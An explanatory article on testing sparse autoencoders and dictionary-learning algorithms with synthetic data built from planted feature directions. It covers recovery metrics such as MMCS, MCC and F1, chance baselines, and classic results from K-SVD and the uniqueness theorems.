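# Recovering planted sparse features from synthetic data as a test of learned dictionaries

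## What a planted-feature test is

A planted-feature test checks a dictionary-learning method on data for which the experimenter already knows the right answer. Dictionary-learning algorithms take a large collection of vectors and search for a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that a weighted sum of only a few of them can rebuild each vector. Researchers who study neural networks use these algorithms to split a network's internal state into parts that a person might be able to name. In a planted-feature test, they instead choose some directions themselves, build artificial vectors from them, run the algorithm on the vectors alone, and measure how closely the learned directions match the chosen ones.

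The test exists because a real network comes with no list of correct directions. Nobody wrote its features in; they emerged during training.

### Directions and superposition

A neural network processes an input layer by layer, and each layer produces a list of numbers. Researchers call this list an activation and treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. In a small language model, an activation might hold 768 numbers for each word fragment of a text. The individual numbers are seldom informative because one number often rises for several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark in *Toy Models of Superposition* that single neurons in large language models seem to rarely track one clean property of the input.

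The linear representation hypothesis instead locates meaning in directions. In the form that Elhage and colleagues popularised, each feature, or property of the input, has its own direction in the space of activations. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a direction for furriness. The further an activation extends along it, the furrier the input. The network may compute furriness in a complicated way, because the hypothesis only requires the last step, from features to activation, to be linear.

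It is not settled how far the hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, while the weak version is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues also counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, up from two in 2022, and found that many of them assume the hypothesis as a basis for tools such as dictionary learning without testing it.

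A space of D dimensions has room for only D perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that a network can represent more than D features by giving each one an *almost* perpendicular direction, which is called superposition. The number of such directions grows exponentially with D, but they overlap slightly. To demonstrate superposition, they trained a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were present most of the time, but it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Rarity matters because an overlap does most of its harm when both features are present together.

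*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) supports the arithmetic by deriving an exponential capacity for a single layer, provided few features are present on each input. But this capacity is not evidence that models use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and notes that neurons could respond to several things for other reasons.

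### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses hold, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a list longer than the number of dimensions, and the task is to work back from many activations to the list. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a network with one hidden layer. Its hidden units are its latents. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of latent values $f$, most of them zero, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

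$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets low values to zero. A latent fires on a sample when its value there is above zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's decoder direction, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of directions, the same form that the linear hypothesis gives to the activation itself. The columns together are the learned dictionary. Training lowers a loss with two parts:

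$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty $S$ on using many latents, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. There is a tradeoff between the two because using more latents almost always makes the reconstruction more accurate.

Four variants recur in this literature, and they differ in how they keep $f$ sparse. The L1 SAE uses a ReLU to set negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the latent values, which also shrinks the values of latents that ought to fire. The TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each sample. The BatchTopK SAE, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the n × k largest values across a batch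 of n samples, so individual samples can use more or fewer than k latents. The JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues' *Jumping Ahead* (2024), learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero, and adds a fixed penalty for each latent that fires, whatever its size.

A low loss means that the SAE rebuilds activations accurately from few latents, but its decoder directions may not be the ones the network uses. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE has unlimited latents and only one fires on each sample. This SAE could have a latent for every direction in the space and reconstruct everything perfectly, but its dictionary would reveal no structure.

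Researchers working on real networks have had to rely on indirect evidence. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They acknowledged that they had no gold standard for the quality of a dictionary. They used the training loss as a proxy and also read the texts on which particular latents fired. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Reading these texts can show that a latent is intelligible, but not that the network uses that direction as a unit, or how many other features the dictionary missed. Gao and colleagues came closer to a known set of correct features by using 61 classification tasks for properties that a good dictionary ought to contain, such as sentiment or the language of a text. They noted that this approach relies on strong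 assumptions about which features are natural. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), only synthetic models allow anyone to compute the true quality of an SAE.

In a planted-feature test, researchers make the data themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes this as a lower-bound test. The artificial data obeys the linear hypothesis by construction, which is the situation SAEs were designed for, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a real language model.

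### The generating recipe

The recipe is much the same from study to study. In the general form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give, it runs as follows.

1. Draw N directions in D dimensions. For each one, draw D numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide the resulting vector by its length, so that its length becomes 1. These unit vectors $d_1, \dots, d_N$ are the planted features. If N is larger than D, the data contains superposition from the start.
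2. For each sample, decide which features fire. In the simplest version every feature gets its own coin toss, with probability $p_i$ of firing. The sum of these probabilities is the L0 of the data, the average number of features that fire on a sample.
3. Draw a positive magnitude $c_i$ for each feature that fires, and set $c_i$ to zero for the rest.
4. Add up the results to get the artificial activation:

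$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, d_i + b$$

   The bias $b$ is optional. It is a constant offset, the same for every sample.

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a million samples or more, and train the SAE on the vectors $x$ alone. The planted directions and the magnitudes stay out of training.
6. Compare the decoder directions with the planted ones, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

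### One sample by hand

Take three planted features in two dimensions: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Each has length 1. Let each fire with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and leave out the bias. Suppose that on one sample the coin tosses come up for features 1 and 3, with magnitudes 2 and 1. The artificial activation is then

$$x = 2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (1.4,\ 0.8)$$

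The SAE receives only the pair (1.4, 0.8). Even someone who knows all three directions couldn't tell from this pair alone which features fired, because 0.8 times $d_1$ plus 1 times $d_2$ also gives (1.4, 0.8). An encoder that only measured how far the activation extends along each planted direction would get 1.4 for feature 1, 1.48 for feature 2 and −0.2 for feature 3. The highest reading would be for feature 2, which is silent, and the reading for feature 3, which fired, would be negative. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of cross-talk between overlapping directions interference.

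A single sample therefore gives very little information, and recovery has to rely on the pattern across many samples. With these probabilities, no feature fires on about 73% of samples, exactly one fires on 24%, and two or three fire on the remaining 3%. Roughly nine in ten of the nonzero samples lie exactly on one of three rays from the origin. These rays are the planted directions, and a person could see them on a scatter plot.

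In realistic versions of the data, features are easier to tell apart because they overlap much less. The typical cosine similarity between random directions shrinks as $1/\sqrt{D}$ and is around 0.04 in 768 dimensions, while the three features above have overlaps between 0.28 and 0.6. But dozens of features may fire on each sample, which makes recovery harder. Samples with a single feature then almost never occur, so the feature directions no longer show up as separate rays in the data.

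### What the experimenter has to assume

Every setting in the recipe is an assumption about real networks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that nobody knows the right values for the number of features, how much they overlap, or how strongly they depend on each other. Published set-ups therefore differ a good deal.

The synthetic dataset in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is small, with 100 planted features in 50 dimensions. Exactly five features, picked at random, fire on each sample. Their magnitudes are the absolute values of normal draws plus 0.5. A bias in one coordinate imitates the large constant offsets found in some real activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Each feature fires independently at random, with an average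 of 20 firing per sample, and the magnitudes come from a log-normal distribution concentrated around 1.

The ratio of features to dimensions determines how crowded the space is. It is 2 to 1 in the small set-up and 32 to 1 in the large one. Korznikov and colleagues defend the higher ratio by noting that SAEs in practice have 32 to 256 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. But researchers choose how large to make their dictionaries, so this is only weak evidence of how many features a network has. Both set-ups also assume that feature directions are random, whereas related features may well lie near each other in a real network.

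The test's designer also chooses how to set L0, the number of features that fire in each sample. Fixing it at five means assuming that every input is equally rich, and a TopK SAE with k set to five has the same assumption built in. Deciding by coin toss whether each feature fires lets L0 vary from sample to sample.

Planted features can all fire equally often or at different rates. Korznikov and colleagues tested both cases. In one, every feature fires on 0.625% of samples. In the other, the rates range from about one sample in 16 to about one in 300,000. They chose the unequal rates to reflect the long tail of rarely firing latents in SAEs trained on real models.

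Both set-ups treat the features as independent or nearly so. Fixing the count at five makes them slightly dependent, because once one feature has fired, any other fires with probability 4/99 rather than 5/100. In text, however, some concepts tend to occur together, and some imply others, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

Feature magnitudes determine how often a feature fires so weakly that interference could mask it. The small set-up excludes the weakest firings by setting a minimum magnitude of 0.5.

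The last choice, the width of the dictionary, concerns the SAE rather than the data. Both set-ups give the SAE exactly as many latents as there are planted features and set its target L0 to the true value. Both numbers are unknown for a language model, so a matched SAE is given information that would be unavailable there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using fewer latents than planted features because they believe that SAEs on language models always have fewer latents than the model has true features.

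## How recovery is scored

After training, the experimenter has two lists of directions: the N planted features $d_1, \dots, d_N$ and the SAE's m decoder directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$. An SAE learns its latents in no particular order, so $w_i$ need not correspond to $d_i$. Most recovery scores therefore start from the cosine similarity between every planted direction and every learned one, and differ in how they reduce these N × m similarities to a single number.

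### Best match and one-to-one match

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which Conjecture, an AI safety company, brought to this problem in 2022, takes the closest learned direction for each planted feature and averages the results:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\ \cos(d_i, w_j)$$

The score is an average over planted features only, so a latent that is not the best match for any of them has no effect on it. An SAE with all the correct latents would still score 1 if it also had a thousand spurious ones, or if it had learned every feature three times. One latent can also be the best match for several planted features.

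The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows each latent to count only once. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrowed it from independent component analysis, an older family of methods for separating mixed signals. It pairs planted and learned directions one to one and averages the absolute cosine over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m, N)}\ \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \lvert \cos(d_i, w_j) \rvert$$

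Here M ranges over all possible one-to-one pairings. Their number grows factorially, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Taking the highest cosines first can miss the best pairing. Suppose feature A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with two latents, and feature B has cosines of 0.8 and 0.1 with them. Pairing A with the first latent leaves B with the second, for an average of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with the second latent and B with the first, for an average of 0.8.

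The two scores can differ a lot on the same dictionary. Take two planted features, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and an SAE that has learned the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1). The cosines are:

| | Latent (1, 1, 0)/√2 | Latent (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Feature (0, 1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 |

The mixed latent is the best match for both features, so MMCS is 0.71. One-to-one matching assigns the mixed latent to only one feature and the useless latent to the other, so MCC is (0.71 + 0)/2, or about 0.35.

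The gap seems to be smaller on real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the latents of two SAEs trained on one language model and found that the vast majority had the same value under both methods. But they compared two learned dictionaries, so their result is weak evidence about cases where one latent covers several planted features.

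Because MCC takes the absolute value, a latent that points exactly opposite to a planted feature scores a perfect 1. This makes sense for the synthetic data of Song and colleagues, where a feature's coefficient can be positive or negative. It is a problem in the recipe described earlier, where features only add their direction and a latent with the wrong sign can only subtract it. Korznikov and colleagues keep the sign for this kind of data.

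### What a mixture scores

The 0.71 in the example is a special case of a general rule. Suppose one latent mixes k perpendicular features in equal parts. Its direction is $(d_1 + \dots + d_k)/\sqrt{k}$, where dividing by $\sqrt{k}$ brings the length back to 1. The cosine with any one of the features is then

$$\cos\!\left(d_1,\ \frac{d_1 + \dots + d_k}{\sqrt{k}}\right) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

because $d_1$ has a cosine of 1 with itself and 0 with the rest. A mixture of two features scores 0.71 against each, a mixture of four scores 0.5, and a mixture of ten still scores 0.32. If the k features have no better match elsewhere, their MMCS is also $1/\sqrt{k}$, although the SAE has separated none of them.

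One-to-one matching doesn't solve this. If the second latent in the example were (1, −1, 0)/√2 instead of (0, 0, 1), each feature could be matched to its own latent at a cosine of 0.71, and MCC would rise to 0.71, although both latents would still be even mixtures. MCC penalises a shortage of distinct latents, which often but not always accompanies mixing.

Uneven mixtures are even harder to detect. A latent that points along $d_1 + \varepsilon\, d_2$ has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$ with $d_1$. This is 0.995 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and stays above 0.9 until $\varepsilon$ reaches almost 0.5, so a latent can score above 0.9 while containing a substantial amount of another feature.

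### The chance level

A dictionary of random directions scores above zero because, with enough directions, some will land near each planted feature by chance. How near they land depends on the number of latents m and the number of dimensions D.

Fix one planted feature and turn the space so that it lies along the first axis. Its cosine with a random unit vector is then simply that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the D coordinates add up to 1, and on average each contributes equally, so the squared cosine averages 1/D. The cosine itself is centred on zero with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{D}$, and in many dimensions it is close to normally distributed. The chance that a standard normal draw exceeds z falls off roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$. The largest of m draws should sit about where that chance equals 1/m, which is at $z = \sqrt{2 \ln m}$. Multiplying by the typical size gives

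$$\text{expected best match} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{D}}$$

For the set-up of Korznikov and colleagues, with 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, this comes to 0.40. The estimate is somewhat high because the true normal tail is thinner than $e^{-z^2/2}$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the exact distribution of the squared cosine of two random directions, which is a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (D − 1)/2. Under this distribution, the expected best match is about 0.35, so an MMCS of 0.35 in this set-up indicates no learning.

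The same calculation for three published set-ups gives:

| Dimensions D | Random directions m | Estimate | Exact, signed cosine | Exact, absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The bottom row has the dimensions and feature count of SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the same mathematics there, but instead to work out how close a typical planted feature is to its nearest planted neighbour. They give the approximation $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$, which comes to 0.11 for their benchmark, but they report an overlap of about 0.15. The reported value agrees with the exact distribution, so the printed approximation appears to be missing a factor of 2 under the root.

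Dimension matters far more than dictionary size m, which enters only through its logarithm. High scores are therefore easy to get in very small spaces. In two dimensions, the extreme case, five evenly spaced lines are 36 degrees apart, so every direction is within 18 degrees of one of them. The best absolute cosine is then at least 0.95 for any planted feature.

Song and colleagues planted 16 features in only 8 dimensions and reported an MCC of 0.97 for a TopK SAE and 0.63 for a standard one. In that space, a random dictionary's best absolute match is 0.68, according to the table. One-to-one matching lowers this to roughly 0.6, so the standard SAE may have done little better than chance. The TopK SAE clearly did, but the useful part of the scale ran only from about 0.6 to 1.

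In a high-dimensional space, random directions have a low matched cosine, so nearly all of the scale is usable and failure is easy to recognise. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on up to 12,288 planted features in 768 dimensions. The largest SAE had an average matched cosine of 0.18, compared with almost 0.15 for random directions.

### Dictionaries of the wrong size

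MCC divides by the smaller of the two dictionary sizes, so when the SAE has fewer latents than there are planted features, the score covers only as many features as there are latents. An SAE with 4,096 latents, each pointing exactly along a different one of 16,384 planted features, would have an MCC of 1 while missing three quarters of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend these sizes for their benchmark, so a perfect MCC there would mean that the SAE's latents are correct, but not that it found every feature. The same SAE would have an MMCS of about 0.35, because MMCS averages over all the planted features and most of them would have only a chance match.

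Song and colleagues tested an even larger mismatch by training SAEs with 80 latents on data with 800 planted features. They reported an MCC of 0.75, although at least 720 of the features had no latent of their own.

When the SAE has more latents than there are planted features, MCC ignores the extra latents, as MMCS does. Song and colleagues also gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 planted features, and it scored 0.95. Half of its latents went unpaired, and the score would be the same whether those were duplicates, mixtures or noise. MCC penalises duplicates and spurious latents only when the SAE has no spare latents.

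### Counting features and latents

An average can hide very different outcomes. An MMCS of 0.71 might mean that every feature sits in an even mixture with one other, or that the SAE recovered about 70% of the features exactly and has nothing near the rest. Counting the features above some cosine threshold $\tau$ separates the two cases:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\big\{\, i : \max_j \cos(d_i, w_j) > \tau \,\big\}\Big|$$

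*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) calls this the Feature Recovery Rate. Korznikov and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 on their data with equally frequent features, and a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200. The SAE still explained about 67% of the variance, which could seem reasonable if the directions weren't checked.

The measure's weakness is its threshold. Paulo and Belrose used 0.7 to count the latents that two SAEs share. Applied to planted features, that threshold would count an even mixture of two orthogonal features as a recovery of both, because its cosine with each is about 0.71. A threshold of 0.8 would count neither, but it would still accept a latent with up to three quarters as much of a second feature as of the first. Chance matches are also common in low dimensions. In 8 dimensions, about 44% of planted features have an absolute cosine above 0.7 with at least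 one of 16 random directions. Like MMCS, the count ignores latents that are not needed for a match.

To compute uniqueness, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find the planted feature closest to each latent, count the distinct features among these matches, and divide by the number of latents. Ten latents that all point along the same feature add only one to the count, so duplicates lower the score.

Uniqueness does not measure how good the matches are. Every latent has a closest feature, even if the cosine is tiny. In the example with two latents, the useless latent (0, 0, 1) is equally far from both features, so uniqueness is 0.5 or 1 depending on how the software breaks ties. Random directions also score well. If 4,096 latents were each matched to one of 16,384 features at random, they would cover about 3,600 different features, for a uniqueness of 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report 0.83 for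 one type of SAE on their benchmark, which is below this chance level.

Some wasted latents can be identified without planted features. Choi and colleagues call a latent dead if it fires on fewer than one sample in a million. They group the remaining latents into clusters in which every pair's cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, and count every member of a cluster as a duplicate. Their result also depends on the threshold, so they average over four thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.

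### Whether a latent fires at the right time

All the cosine-based scores use only the decoder. Replacing a trained encoder with random numbers would make latents fire on the wrong samples, but it would not change MMCS, MCC, the share recovered or uniqueness. Yet anyone who uses an SAE to find out what a network represents on a given input relies on the encoder.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat each latent as a detector for its closest planted feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is really present. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

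$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 samples, and its latent fires on 80 samples, 60 of them correctly. Precision is 60/80 = 0.75, recall is 60/100 = 0.6, and F1 is 0.67. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a latent that never fired would be right on 99% of samples.

F1 can also reveal that a latent mixes two features. If each feature fires independently on 10% of samples, and the latent (1, 1, 0)/√2 fires whenever either of its two features does, then the latent fires on 19% of samples. Its recall for each feature is perfect, but its precision is only 0.53, so its F1 is 0.69.

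An SAE can recover the directions of planted features much better than it detects when those features fire. Matching Pursuit SAEs, for example, choose their latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. On the SynthSAEBench data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that these SAEs have an MCC of 0.69 for directions but an F1 of only 0.45 for firing.

F1 also has limitations. It treats any value above zero as a firing, so a latent that fires at the right times but at half the correct strength still gets a perfect score. It is averaged over latents, so a planted feature without a latent does not lower the score. And each latent is scored against the planted feature closest to it in direction, so a latent that tracks one feature perfectly but points slightly closer to another will score badly.

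Correlating each latent's values with the true coefficients across many samples tests both when the latent is active and how strongly. Choi and colleagues did this for SAEs trained on 3,072 planted features. A ReLU SAE matched the planted directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98, but its values had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. They then kept the decoder fixed and computed the best sparse values for each sample by direct optimisation instead of using the encoder. The correlation rose to 0.98 and explained variance rose from 0.66 to 0.89, so most of the remaining error had come from the encoder. Correlation doesn't change when all of a latent's values are multiplied by the same number, so it misses uniform shrinkage, which an L1 penalty tends to cause.

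These scores do not have standard names. Choi and colleagues use "MCC" for their correlation of coefficients and call the matched cosine "decoder cosine similarity". Their use of MCC is close to the older one in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020), where it also correlates latent values with true factors over samples. An MCC of 0.83 can therefore describe agreement between directions or between values, depending on the paper.

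## Planted dictionaries in signal processing and the theorems about them

Signal-processing researchers ran planted-feature tests long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. They wanted to describe images and sounds with few components. They call each direction in a dictionary an atom and each data vector a signal. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) introduced the dictionary-learning algorithm K-SVD and tested it on synthetic signals before applying it to photographs.

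### The K-SVD test

K-SVD alternates between two steps. The first holds the dictionary fixed and finds a sparse code for each signal, which is a set of coefficients that rebuilds the signal from a few atoms. Aharon and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit for this step, a greedy method that adds one atom at a time. The second step updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, the algorithm collects the signals that use it, subtracts what the other atoms contribute, and replaces the atom with the single direction that best fits the remainder. A singular value decomposition (the SVD in the name) gives that direction and its new coefficients. K-SVD has no encoder network, so it has to solve for each signal's code afresh.

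For the test, Aharon and colleagues planted 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions and generated 1,500 signals, each a weighted sum of three atoms chosen at random. One version of the data had no noise. The others had signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 20 and 30 decibels, meaning the signal had 10, 100 or 1,000 times the power of the noise. K-SVD ran for at most 80 iterations. Like the matched SAEs described earlier, it had the true dictionary size and sparsity, since it learned 50 atoms and used exactly three per signal.

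They counted a planted atom as recovered if its closest learned atom satisfied

$$1 - \lvert \cos(d_i, w_j) \rvert < 0.01$$

This is the share-recovered measure with a threshold of 0.99, which is much stricter than the 0.7 or 0.8 common in work on SAEs. A learned atom that passes can still be a mix of two perpendicular planted atoms, with the second weighted about 14% as much as the first. The probability that any of 50 random directions in 20 dimensions comes this close to a given planted atom is below one in a trillion, so chance matches are not a concern.

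They ran 50 trials per noise level and compared K-SVD with two older algorithms: the method of optimal directions (MOD), which refits the whole dictionary at once while holding the coefficients fixed, and a Bayesian method by Kreutz-Delgado and colleagues. K-SVD recovered more atoms than the Bayesian method, although the gap narrowed with a smaller dictionary and more iterations. The paper shows the counts only as a graph, but *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design*, by the same authors, gives figures for a related test. In that test, they planted 30 atoms in 20 dimensions and mixed seven of them in each of 1,000 signals. K-SVD recovered between 94% and 100% of the atoms at 20 decibels and above.

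Sadeghi, Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2013), in *Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, repeated the test with 50 atoms in 20 dimensions and varied the number of atoms per signal. Their results for MOD, averaged over 30 trials, were:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | 3 atoms per signal | 4 atoms | 5 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 85.4% | 77.3% | 7.7% |
| 20 dB | 91.5% | 91.8% | 87.9% |
| 30 dB | 88.9% | 92.2% | 91.6% |
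| 100 dB | 90.6% | 91.7% | 90.9% |

The top right corner shows that recovery can fail suddenly when noise and density rise together. In the bottom row, noise is negligible at 100 decibels, so it can't explain why MOD still missed about one atom in ten. The signals must have contained enough information to find at least some of the missing atoms, because a modified version of MOD recovered 94% of all the atoms with three atoms per signal.

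Recovery is also worse when data is scarce. In *ℓ1-K-SVD* (2014), which uses the same dictionary size and 0.99 threshold, K-SVD recovered fewer than 20% of the atoms from 200 signals.

An algorithm can fail to recover a planted atom for several reasons. The data may admit a second dictionary that is just as sparse. The algorithm's objective may have its minimum at a dictionary other than the planted one. Or the minimum may be at the planted dictionary, but the algorithm may get stuck before reaching it. Most theorems on dictionary learning address one of these problems at a time, and a proof about one doesn't settle the others.

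### Why sparse data can determine a dictionary

A small example has four planted atoms in three dimensions, whose lengths don't matter here: $a_1 = (1,0,0)$, $a_2 = (0,1,0)$, $a_3 = (0,0,1)$ and $a_4 = (1,1,1)$. Each signal is a weighted sum of two atoms, with arbitrary coefficients. Each pair of atoms spans a plane through the origin, so the signals lie on six planes, and someone who didn't know the atoms could find those planes from enough signals.

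The planted directions are the four lines on which three planes meet. Each atom lies on three planes because it pairs with each of the other three atoms. The planes also meet along three other lines, but only two planes pass through each of these. For example, the plane of $a_1$ and $a_2$ crosses the plane of $a_3$ and $a_4$ along (1, 1, 0).

No different set of four atoms can rebuild the same signals using two atoms per signal, provided the data include seven signals from each planted plane, no two of them in the same direction. The pairs of atoms in a second dictionary would span at most six planes, so at least two of the seven signals from any planted plane must lie on the same one of those planes. Two distinct directions fix a plane, so the planted plane is also one of the second dictionary's planes. This holds for all six planted planes, so the two dictionaries have the same planes and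 hence the same four atoms.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove uniqueness for dictionaries of general size. They assume that no two different codes with at most k nonzero coefficients produce the same signal, and that the data include enough signals in general position for each possible set of k atoms. Any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds all of the signals from k atoms each must then equal the planted one, up to the order and scale of the atoms. It doesn't matter which algorithm found it. (The four-atom example breaks the first assumption, since (1, 1, 0) is both $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_4 - a_3$. But this happens only on the three extra lines, which random signals almost never hit.)

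The weakness of this approach is that it requires so much data. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gives the older requirement as k + 1 signals for every possible set of k atoms. The K-SVD test has 19,600 possible sets of three atoms, so it would need 78,400 signals, but Aharon and colleagues used 1,500. The data of Korznikov and colleagues has 3,200 features, with about 20 firing per sample, which gives more than $10^{51}$ possible sets of 20. The condition is sufficient for uniqueness, but the success of K-SVD suggests that it is far from necessary.

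Uniqueness still depends on which combinations occur, and losing one pair out of six can destroy it. Suppose that $a_3$ and $a_4$ never occur together, so that one of the six planes disappears. The dictionary $a_1$, $a_2$, (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) then rebuilds every remaining signal from at most two atoms. For instance, the signal $a_1 + 3a_3 = (1, 0, 3)$ equals $-2a_1 + 3\,(1, 0, 1)$.

Two features of SAE data could restore it. The rival code for (1, 0, 3) has a negative coefficient, which an SAE with nonnegative latents can't produce. And if $a_3$ sometimes fires alone, the rival dictionary needs two atoms for that signal and the planted one needs only one, so the planted dictionary is sparser on average. Neither helps in general, and concepts that exclude each other are common in text. The K-SVD test avoids the problem by drawing atoms at random. Most sets of three never occur in its 1,500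 signals, but each pair occurs between three and four times on average.

### Theorems for random data

Later theorems need far fewer samples because they assume random coefficients. As before, D is the number of dimensions, N the number of planted features, p the probability that a feature fires, k the number of features that fire on a sample, and T the number of samples.

Spielman and colleagues prove uniqueness for noiseless data from a square dictionary, where N equals D and the features are linearly independent. Each feature fires independently with the same probability p, which lies between 1/D and a constant, and the coefficients come from a symmetric distribution. If T exceeds a constant times D log D, then with high probability every rival dictionary has a feature that fires more often than any planted one does. In 768 dimensions, D log D is only about 5,100.

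Their argument for the square case (N = D) is that mixing planted features makes a feature fire more often. The coefficients in any rival dictionary must be linear combinations of the planted ones, and a combination of two planted features is nonzero on nearly every sample where either fires, which is almost twice as many samples as for one feature. The argument fails when N is larger than D, because the coefficients are then no longer a linear function of the data.

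Uniqueness doesn't provide a practical way to find the dictionary. Counting nonzero coefficients makes for an intractable optimisation problem, so algorithms usually minimise something smoother, such as the sum of the absolute coefficients. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, asked when the planted dictionary is a local minimum of that sum, subject to exact reconstruction and atoms of length 1. They also assume a square dictionary and no noise. Every feature fires independently with probability p < 4/5, and its coefficient is then a normal draw centred on zero. For each feature, take its cosines with all the others and compute the root of the sum of their squares. Let $\mu_2$ be the largest result. The planted dictionary is a local minimum with high probability if

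$$\mu_2 < 1 - p - \sqrt{\frac{\pi N}{2T}}$$

and T is at least of the order of N log N.

Even random directions, the standard way of planting features, narrowly miss this condition. The squared cosine of two random directions averages 1/D, so in a square dictionary of them, each feature's squared cosines with the others sum to about 1, and $\mu_2$ is also about 1. Recovery may still succeed, since the condition is only sufficient, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

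Gribonval and Schnass prove only that the planted dictionary is a local minimum. An algorithm that starts close enough will settle there, but one that starts elsewhere might settle at another minimum. In two-dimensional experiments, they found no other minima when the features fired rarely enough and overlapped little. They left the general case open. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extends the local result to dictionaries with more features than dimensions. Schnass's *Dictionary Identification Results for K-SVD with Sparsity Parameter 1* gives a comparable result for the K-SVD objective when it fits one atom per signal. This result requires symmetric random coefficients and a tight frame, which is a dictionary whose atoms cover all directions evenly.

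### Algorithms that provably arrive

Spielman and colleagues also gave an algorithm, ER-SpUD, that recovers the planted dictionary. It searches for a weighted sum of the coordinates that is zero on nearly all samples, since such a sum should track a single feature. Each search is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. The algorithm succeeds with high probability if T exceeds a constant times $D^2 \log^2 D$ and the expected number of features firing per sample is at most a constant times $\sqrt{D}$. Spielman and colleagues also prove that the algorithm's simpler version fails when slightly more than $\sqrt{D}$ features fire per sample, so the limit on firing is close to the best possible for this method.

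In 768 dimensions, uniqueness holds even if a constant fraction of the 768 features fire on each sample, but the guarantee for ER-SpUD stops at around 28 features per sample, up to a constant factor. Between these limits, the data determine the dictionary, but nobody has shown that ER-SpUD can find it.

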